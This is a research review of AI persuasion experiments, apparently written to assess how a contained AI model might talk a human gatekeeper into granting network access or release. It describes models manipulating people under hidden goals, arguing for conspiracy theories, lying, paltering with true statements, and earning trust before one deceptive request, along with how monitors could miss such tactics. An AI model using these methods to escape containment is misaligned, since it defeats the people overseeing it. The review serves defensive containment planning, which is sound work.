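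When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when two people debated without them. In a simpler analysis, this came to about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Without the details, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so it may have had no advantage. Human opponents did no better with the details than without them.

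The paper originally concluded that personal details made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but this result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 and withdrew the conclusion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger experiment with 76,977 UK adults, suggests that personalisation does help, but only slightly. Personalising the AI's arguments moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point.

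People also tended to finish the debates more convinced of the side they had been told to argue, except when GPT-4 had personal details about them. Requiring a gatekeeper to write down the case for refusing a request may therefore make her harder to persuade.

The quiz experiment comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers they were promoting. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the persuader could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

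| Persuader argued for | Chose that answer with Claude | Chose that answer with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Many of the people who chose the wrong answer would have done so anyway. A control group that took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with that group, accuracy fell by 15.1 percentage points when Claude argued for the wrong answer and by 7.8 points when a paid human did. Claude's effect was about twice as large, although most people still resisted Claude.

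A later version of the paper adds a second model, DeepSeek v3, and a closer look at what happened over the ten questions. DeepSeek had no significant lead over humans overall or when it argued for the right answer. It did better than humans only when it argued for the wrong answer, by 6.5 points. The researchers compared it with the earlier human persuaders instead of recruiting new ones, so this is weaker evidence than the Claude result.

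Claude's lead also shrank with repetition. It started at about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. Human persuaders stayed as persuasive over the same ten questions. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed after the same experience, which suggests that Claude's drop didn't occur just because quiz takers who know more are more likely both to have that experience and to resist afterwards.

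People seem to have trusted the AI less after they caught it being wrong or misleading. The same distrust would protect a gatekeeper against a model that often makes bad arguments, but she would have little reason to distrust one that had been right about a hundred software packages before it misled her about the next.

### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find people who can out-persuade AI. It covers four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

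In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed the proposal by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

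| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which issues everyone would discuss, and earned an average bonus of £8.50 per conversation on top of their hourly pay. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

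Skill helped, since the debaters moved opinions almost twice as far as the random laypeople, a gap of 3.6 points. But the gap between the debaters and the AI was larger.

The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI and found none among the 275 people in the first two experiments. They could have missed a rare, exceptionally persuasive person, because debaters in the first experiment held only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person's ability well, and the main estimation method pulled each person's score towards the group average. However, there was little sign that people within a group differed much.

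The numbers most relevant to a gatekeeper are for people who initially opposed the proposal. After talking with the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. Like a release rate, these percentages measure how many people switched sides, while the table shows only average shifts. But switching sides here meant crossing the midpoint of an opinion scale, which didn't commit people to anything.

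The comparison was mostly fair, but some conditions favored the AI. The researchers told the AI to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked best in their earlier research, while the humans chose their own approach. Everyone typed to strangers, and the humans couldn't paste in prepared text. A good negotiator might do better face to face, or with someone who already trusted them. The experiments didn't include salespeople, politicians or professional fraudsters.

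### Coaching the humans, slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place.

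After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Without limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made a version that matched the debaters on both, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

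None of these experiments coached the people on the receiving end, which is what an organisation would do with its gatekeepers.

### Why many claims persuade

The best explanation for these results is that the AI persuades more people by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely, and about 12 when it had to keep to human length and speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

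The levers study had suggested the same thing a year earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and told them to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

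Each additional claim probably adds less than the one before. If every claim added 0.3 points, cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 would have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

A model's size was a poor guide to its persuasiveness. Training with ten times more computing power added an estimated 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one that a second model rated most persuasive. This made it about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that a small contained model is a weak persuader.

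The evidence for the information explanation has gaps, partly because the researchers never varied the number of claims by itself. The limit on the AI changed the length and the delay together, so we don't know which mattered. A slow partner may also be less pleasant to talk to, and people did enjoy those conversations less. But their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their enjoyment, which fits the information explanation better.

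The earlier experiments fit this explanation less well. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and it at least matched humans who wrote more. In the quiz, Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders, but Liu and colleagues found that length explained little once they accounted for other features of its language. The use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" did predict compliance, and Claude used them more than people did. In the 2026 experiments, however, the AI used fewer such words than its human rivals. Perhaps confidence matters more on a trivia question, where there is little to say, and volume matters more on a policy issue with dozens of relevant facts. A request for network access could be either kind of question, depending on how much the gatekeeper lets the model explain.

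In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, University of Washington researcher Jillian Fisher suspects that facts work so well for chatbots because people think machines make fewer mistakes than humans do. That can't fully explain the effect, because humans who made more claims in the 2026 experiments were also more persuasive. Fisher's own research found that people who know more about how AI works are less susceptible to it, so an engineer may be harder to persuade as a gatekeeper.

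When models made more claims, a smaller share of them were accurate. In the levers study, 81% of all claims were accurate, but accuracy for the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions stressed facts and evidence. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A gatekeeper may therefore face a long case for access that is mostly true, with false statements scattered through it.

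### Fifteen pence

In the fourth experiment, people talked with one of 18 professional canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had already raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence.

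Releasing an AI is a yes-or-no decision, so the share of people who gave anything is a closer parallel than the average gift. That share was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Much of the AI's lead therefore came from larger gifts rather than from more people giving.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the stakes were also tiny. Nobody had told the participants not to donate, either. Linch and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, both doubt that AI has as much influence outside such experiments as their results suggest.

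### How fast the effects fade

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the same questions after five to ten months. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, its participants got another £1 to share, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but there is no obvious way that would have exaggerated the fading.

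Other experiments suggest that much of the effect fades early, though the speed varies with the subject. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot that explained Republican views, but only about 21% of the effect remained a week later. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI initially corrected false beliefs more than a textbook passage did, but the difference had shrunk two months later.

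Some effects of AI persuasion have lasted weeks or months. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgments that lasted two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

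If a gatekeeper releases the AI and changes her mind a month later, the AI is already out. The fact that persuasion fades therefore helps only if the organisation makes her wait before she acts, or lets her withdraw what she granted. The shortest of these follow-ups came after a week, so they can't show whether waiting overnight would be enough. If access expired after a few days, she would have to decide again when the argument was less fresh, although the model could also make its case again.

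### What this means for a gatekeeper

The most practical lesson is that an organisation can limit how much a contained model writes and how fast it replies. In the 2026 experiments, these limits removed the AI's whole lead over elite debaters, but left it as persuasive as a coached one. Limits like these can therefore bring the danger down to what skilled people already pose, but that danger is not low. At Twente, undergraduates with a script persuaded 40% of unwarned staff to run an unknown program.

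The restricted AI wrote only about 350 words in a whole conversation, but a model that works with the same engineer every day could make all 37 of its claims in three such conversations. A limit on the total argument for each request would be safer than a limit on each message, though it would also make it harder for an honest model to explain a complicated reason for needing access.

How far these results apply to a gatekeeper depends on what she has to decide. The participants could change their minds about a policy and lose nothing. An engineer under an absolute rule can agree with every claim the model makes and still refuse. If the rule lets her open a connection when the task needs one, she has to judge whether it does. Her position is then more like the quiz taker's, because she could lose something by being misled and may not be able to check the answer. The model's advantage over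 human persuaders therefore matters more when the rule leaves more to her judgment.

The engineer probably knows a lot about the system she guards, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But she also starts out opposed to the request, and the lead was much larger among people who disagreed at the start (8.7 points, compared with 3.7 among those who mostly agreed). Some of that difference may exist only because people who already agree have less room to move further toward agreement.

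The AI's lead also seems to depend on having a conversation. In the phishing trials, where the AI sent one email and couldn't reply, it did not beat the human experts, though one of the two AIs was weak. The meta-analysis that found no average difference also mostly compared single messages. An organisation could therefore let a model submit one short written request, without letting it respond to the engineer's doubts. This would make the model less persuasive, but it could still have some influence. In the levers study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, about two thirds as far as a conversation did.

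## Hidden aims, false claims and trust built over time

The AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argued openly for one side and talked with each person once. A contained model could also hide its aims, make false claims and work with the same engineer for months. Researchers have mostly studied these dangers one at a time, and with members of the public or students instead of gatekeepers.

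### Advisers with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reported a trial in which 233 people faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which suited the situation best. People rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again. Some got a neutral adviser, some got one with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and others got one with both a hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

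The hidden goal made people's odds of preferring a worse option roughly 5 to 8 times as high. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an article about the version of the study published in PNAS, reports that preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones. The adviser with only a hidden goal could do just as well as the one that also had psychological tactics.

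Between 76% and 87% of people called the two dishonest versions of the adviser helpful despite their bad advice, compared with 97.5% (financial) and 87.2% (emotional) for the neutral version. An organisation that asked its engineers whether a model seemed helpful would therefore learn very little about the model's aims.

If such advice works partly because its goal is hidden, revealing the goal should make it less effective. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before a political conversation with a chatbot. The card disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them and its exact instructions. This made the chatbot less persuasive, even though the researchers had chosen issues on which AI had been persuasive before. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning also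 offers some protection.

A gatekeeper can easily be given the general warning, but nobody can tell her the model's real goal if the model is being contained because nobody knows what that goal is.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Google DeepMind's nine studies were much larger than Sabour's trial and also measured what people did with money. Akbulut and colleagues compared one-sided information cards with two conditions in which Gemini 3 Pro had a covert goal. Under "explicit steering", they instructed the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Under "non-explicit steering", they instructed it not to deceive people or make things up. Participants in these two conditions had at least five exchanges with the model.

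In the policy studies, participants could then sign a petition (the commitment in principle) and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group (the commitment with money). In the finance studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

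| Domain | Changing sides | Commitment in principle | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No significant effect |
| Finance | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No significant effect | Both AI conditions beat the cards |
| Health | Only explicit steering beat the cards | No significant effect | No significant effect |

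The model affected what people did with money only in the finance studies. Even there, it had argued for one fund over another, and participants heard about the bonus only after they had chosen a strategy. The conversation probably made people more confident in their choice and so more willing to bet on it. This differs from talking someone into a payment, but it could matter for a gatekeeper who makes a series of related decisions after a model has influenced the first.

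In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet explicit steering had no detectable advantage in changing people's policy views or getting them to sign petitions.

One likely reason is that the model already had enough honest-looking material to make a one-sided case. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight tactics, including guilt, false promises and pressure to conform, but not the selective use of facts. A monitor that checked only for those eight could miss a calm, one-sided case for network access.

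Manipulative instructions got more people to change sides about supplements, and in the finance studies they strengthened views that people already leaned towards. Without these instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views about supplements, perhaps because a model that has to be honest about a supplement also discusses its side effects.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another, and warns that behaviour in the lab does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Estimating how often network engineers would release an AI would therefore require a study of network engineers.

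### Will a model try when someone asks it to?

In the DeepMind studies, the researchers supplied the covert goal. FAR.AI has tested how readily models accept harmful ones. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) had one AI play a persuader and another the person it was talking to, while a third judged whether the persuader had tried to persuade. They didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Many models were willing to argue for harmful things, including some they would always refuse to help with if asked directly.

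By February 2026, the leading companies had diverged on whether their models would try to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to do so, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

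These tests measure whether a model obeys a user with bad intentions, whereas a contained model seeking more access would be acting on its own behalf. A request for a software package does not resemble an attempt to radicalise someone, so safeguards that recognise extreme topics would not be triggered. The tests also use a simulated listener, which is a weakness because Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

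### Lies, and true statements that mislead

A model can also refuse to argue for one kind of claim but agree to argue for another. Claude almost never argued for extremism in the FAR.AI tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories 97% of the time when researchers told it to. The 97% figure comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it.

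In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about the same in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. About 91% of the theories were false, so on average the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

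The averages hide a difference in how often people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. This matters for a decision like a release because a gatekeeper who is firmly opposed to a request needs a large change of mind to approve it, and false cases produced fewer of those. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, but they found it again in the fourth experiment.

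In the first experiment, people also rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked them, and thought its arguments were stronger. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found half plausible, so the AI's agreement flattered their judgment. An engineer who already suspects that a restriction is pointless would be in a similar position when a model agrees with her.

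In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its ability to debunk the theories hardly changed. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't make the case for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing accurate facts.

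When the model did make the case, it kept 64% of its original effect. It could do this by paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression, such as by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Even before the instruction, most of its claims had been accurate. A colleague might check each sentence of a model's request for access, find nothing wrong, and still approve something dangerous.

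The fourth experiment compared four newer models. The researchers gave all of them permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | Clearly false claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

Lies made up about half as large a share of Claude's claims as of Grok's and Gemini's, and Claude was at least as persuasive. GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and debunked the theory, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of assignment. But GPT-5.2 and the truthful version of GPT-4o were responding to instructions from other people. An organisation can't assume that a model with a hidden aim of its own will obey an instruction to tell the truth.

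Corrections more than reversed the AI's effect on people's beliefs. After the conversations in which the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and another AI rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary model, belief also ended below its starting point, but by only 3.2 points.

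The people making these corrections knew that the AI had been lying, and they stepped in within minutes. A gatekeeper's colleagues would have to discover the lie before she acted. If the AI had misled her using only true statements, they would have no false claim to rebut. The warden in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment may be a better guide to this case, because it warned people about manipulation in general and did so during the conversation.

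### Believing a claim and putting your name to it

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief by 16 to 23 points. But the share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the AI argued against the theory, that share fell by 23.9 percentage points.

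Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading something false can damage their reputation. Nobody posted anything, so the study again measured only what people said they would do. The finding is still encouraging for containment, since a gatekeeper also stakes her reputation on what she approves. An organisation could strengthen that effect by having her post her reasons where colleagues will read them.

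Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Those who trusted AI more were swayed more, whichever side the AI argued, while frequent users of AI were swayed less. An engineer who works with a model every day is a frequent user, but she may also come to trust the model if it does its job well.

### Five questions with the same adviser

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude lost some of its influence over quiz takers after it had argued for wrong answers. The experiment did not show what happens when an adviser with a perfect record then argues for something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling the adviser's record.

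In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser (GPT-4.5) and could change their answers. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and it was right in about half the cases.

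Students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question 95% of the time if it had been right on the first four, 80% if it had been right on two and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. The most worrying result for a gatekeeper is that when the adviser had been right four times and then argued for a false answer, it persuaded 23 of 24 students.

These rates are so high partly because the student had felt very unsure about the fifth question. People that unsure would switch answers about 40% of the time just by guessing again. Even allowing for this, four honest answers were enough to make a lie almost certain to succeed. A contained model could easily give more honest answers than that within a few hours of use.

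People mostly began by trusting the AI adviser and stopped when they saw evidence against it. On the first question, the helpful adviser persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it, and this rose to 95% by the fourth. The consistently wrong adviser started at 56% and fell to 35%.

Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People who got no feedback kept trusting the wrong adviser. It persuaded 48%, and the helpful one 38%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The wrong adviser was sometimes wrong about things they felt sure of, but they didn't notice enough to become more careful.

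Even the students who noticed that the adviser was wrong couldn't tell why. On a seven-point scale, those with the consistently wrong adviser rated the idea that it had made mistakes (5.7) almost the same as the idea that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). An engineer who catches a model in a false statement may therefore report a bug when she should warn others of deception.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. People followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI more than the humans. This is a reason to doubt that engineers will naturally be more suspicious of a model than of a colleague.

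All of this happened in a single sitting, and conversations in the first experiment averaged a little over a minute. Students lost nothing by being wrong, and many had little idea of the answer to begin with. A gatekeeper has more time and more reason to check, but she often gets no feedback, because she can't tell a connection the model quietly misuses from one it uses properly.

An organisation could investigate a sample of past requests and tell the gatekeeper whether the model's reasons were true. That should work well against a model that is often dishonest. A model that was honest until the one request that mattered would be harder to catch, and each check before then would give the gatekeeper another good reason to trust it.

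### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A field experiment from the same month seems to point the other way. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

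Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation, so survey experiments that do force them probably overstate the danger to democracy. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is extremely persuasive in studies, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them. Tadepalli would expect to see results, since campaigns and intelligence agencies could all be using AI to persuade people.

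Jones and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because their students had to discuss every question with the adviser, which guaranteed engagement, one of the five steps to a release. In Kalla's covert group, people engaged only if they happened to bring up the policy, and most people probably don't often talk to a chatbot about economic policy. If covert argument worked as well as open argument, but only one person in eleven had a proper conversation about the policy, the average effect would be about what Kalla found. It would also be the same if everyone had such conversations and covert argument was a tenth as strong. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

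The two experiments also asked people for different things. Jones and colleagues' students wanted the right answer to a question they often couldn't work out themselves, so it made sense to defer to an adviser who seemed to know. Kalla's participants already had a political opinion and hadn't asked anyone to change it. Some of the covert effect may have faded during the eight weeks, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation had lost more than half its effect after a month.

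Jones and colleagues' experiment more closely resembles a gatekeeper's situation when a model asks for access. Her job is to deal with requests, so she can't avoid the subject as a chatbot user can. She often has to rely on the model for facts about its own task, and she has a record of its past behaviour. The condition without feedback fits best if she rarely finds out whether the model's reasons were true.

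Kalla's open conversation came after eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot. An engineer who has worked with a harmless-seeming model for two months before it tries to persuade them is in much the same position. But every participant who had the open conversation had first spent eight weeks with the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity made people easier to persuade.

The covert condition better indicates what a model could achieve between requests, for example by remarking now and then that a restriction is slowing the work down. Its tiny effect suggests that this kind of slow influence is weak. But it may understate the influence on an engineer who deals with the restrictions every day, because the subject would come up far more often than economic policy does in ordinary chats.

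An organisation could avoid much of this problem by giving the decision to someone who doesn't work with the model. That person wouldn't be influenced by months of friendly help, but would also know less about whether the task needed the connection.

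## Tests in which a model plays the human

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the person. Wachowiak and colleagues tested their warden on 120 people and also ran 16,212 simulated conversations. These cost $1,050 in fees, less than seven cents each, and anyone could repeat the final runs in under ten hours. Because nobody gets hurt, developers can also simulate requests that would be unethical to try on people.

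All this is worth little if a simulated person yields to different things from a real one.

### A con artist and a codeword

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes two such tests, which the company once used to rate how dangerous its models' persuasive abilities were. In both, the target was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and ought to use it rationally. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its 1,000 conversations, more often than any other model. But it tended to ask for small sums, and OpenAI's deep research agent took a larger share of the money (21%). Which model is the better manipulator therefore depends on whether the test measures how often a model gets paid or how much it takes. The ranking of two contained models would also depend on the measure if one collected many small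 permissions and the other occasionally got full network access.

In MakeMeSay, the model under test has to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The model wins only if GPT-4o can't guess the word when told about the game afterwards. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research 24%. UK Government BEIS hosts an open version that outsiders can easily run. A developer who tried it on 20 codewords got a success rate of 35%, compared with the 30% OpenAI had published for GPT-4o, but with only 20 games the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

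Neither game gives the model playing the human a duty to refuse, since it is free to give away its $100 in one and to say "crate" in the other. MakeMePay also had no control condition in which the other model just asked for money, so some of the 57% may reflect GPT-4o's willingness to give when asked. MakeMeSay does capture a danger that Yudkowsky's rules excluded, which is that a gatekeeper could release the AI without realizing it.

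### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list

Partly because of these tests, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as a medium risk for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which abilities require extra safeguards. OpenAI already had doubts about the approach, because persuasion outside the lab also depends on personalisation, scale and repeated exposure. Seven weeks later, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the framework's list of abilities. OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

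To stay on the list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow campaign to change public opinion arguably fails the last criterion. Releasing a contained AI could meet it, since that is a single act that may be impossible to undo. A release is less likely to count as measurable, because no existing test tracks how often gatekeepers would give in.

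OpenAI also keeps a second list, of "research categories", for risks that don't yet meet all five criteria. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't on that list either. But two of the categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are related to persuasion. "Long-range autonomy" includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and "undermining safeguards" includes deception.

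OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. But the definition is mainly about elections and public opinion, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no risk levels. It also prefers monitoring after deployment to testing beforehand, which would do little to help an engineer guarding a model that its developer isn't ready to deploy.

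In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. The plans cover monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion.

### Fourteen scenarios

COAX-BENCH, a simulation by Wachowiak and colleagues, is much closer to a gatekeeper's work than OpenAI's games are. In one of its 14 scenarios, a confined AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. In another, someone poses as a researcher to get classified files, and in a third, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model with unresolved problems. The target must always make a definite choice, such as whether to grant access.

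The persuader was the strongest of three models from one developer's family, and the target was the weakest. Persuaders with a hidden goal achieved it 34.7% of the time without a warden, and wardens cut this to 12.3%.

The 34.7% comes from a set of 9,408 of the 16,212 conversations, and most of that set had an honest persuader or a warden. Excluding those leaves about 1,200, if each condition had the same number of conversations. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But success rates ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models. In an analysis that allows for these differences, the average is 32.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.4% to 45.5%. Running the same scenarios another thousand times would hardly narrow that interval, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios.

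For the same reason, 34.7% is not an estimate for the scenario with the confined AI and its operator. The paper gives no separate figure for it.

### Why people gave in more often

In the human experiment, the AI with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as in the simulation. This doesn't show that people are twice as easy to manipulate as models, because the human figure covers four scenarios instead of 14 and one persuader, Gemini 3 Flash, instead of seven. The conversations with people were also slightly longer.

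For a fairer comparison, Wachowiak and colleagues reran the four scenarios used with people, keeping the same persuader and warden but using several models as targets. In the hiring, business strategy and investment scenarios, the success rates without a warden were close to those with people, so much of the gap between 34.7% and 65.4% probably comes from the choice of scenarios and models. The rates were not close in the file access scenario, which is the most like a gatekeeper's decision.

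Even the three close matches depended on averaging over several target models. Any single model predicted people badly because its decisions varied too little from one run to the next. If 10% of engineers would approve a certain connection, a simulated engineer who refuses it every time gives a release rate of zero, no matter how many times the test is repeated. The formula for repeated attempts depends on how much gatekeepers differ, and a single-model simulation gets that variation wrong.

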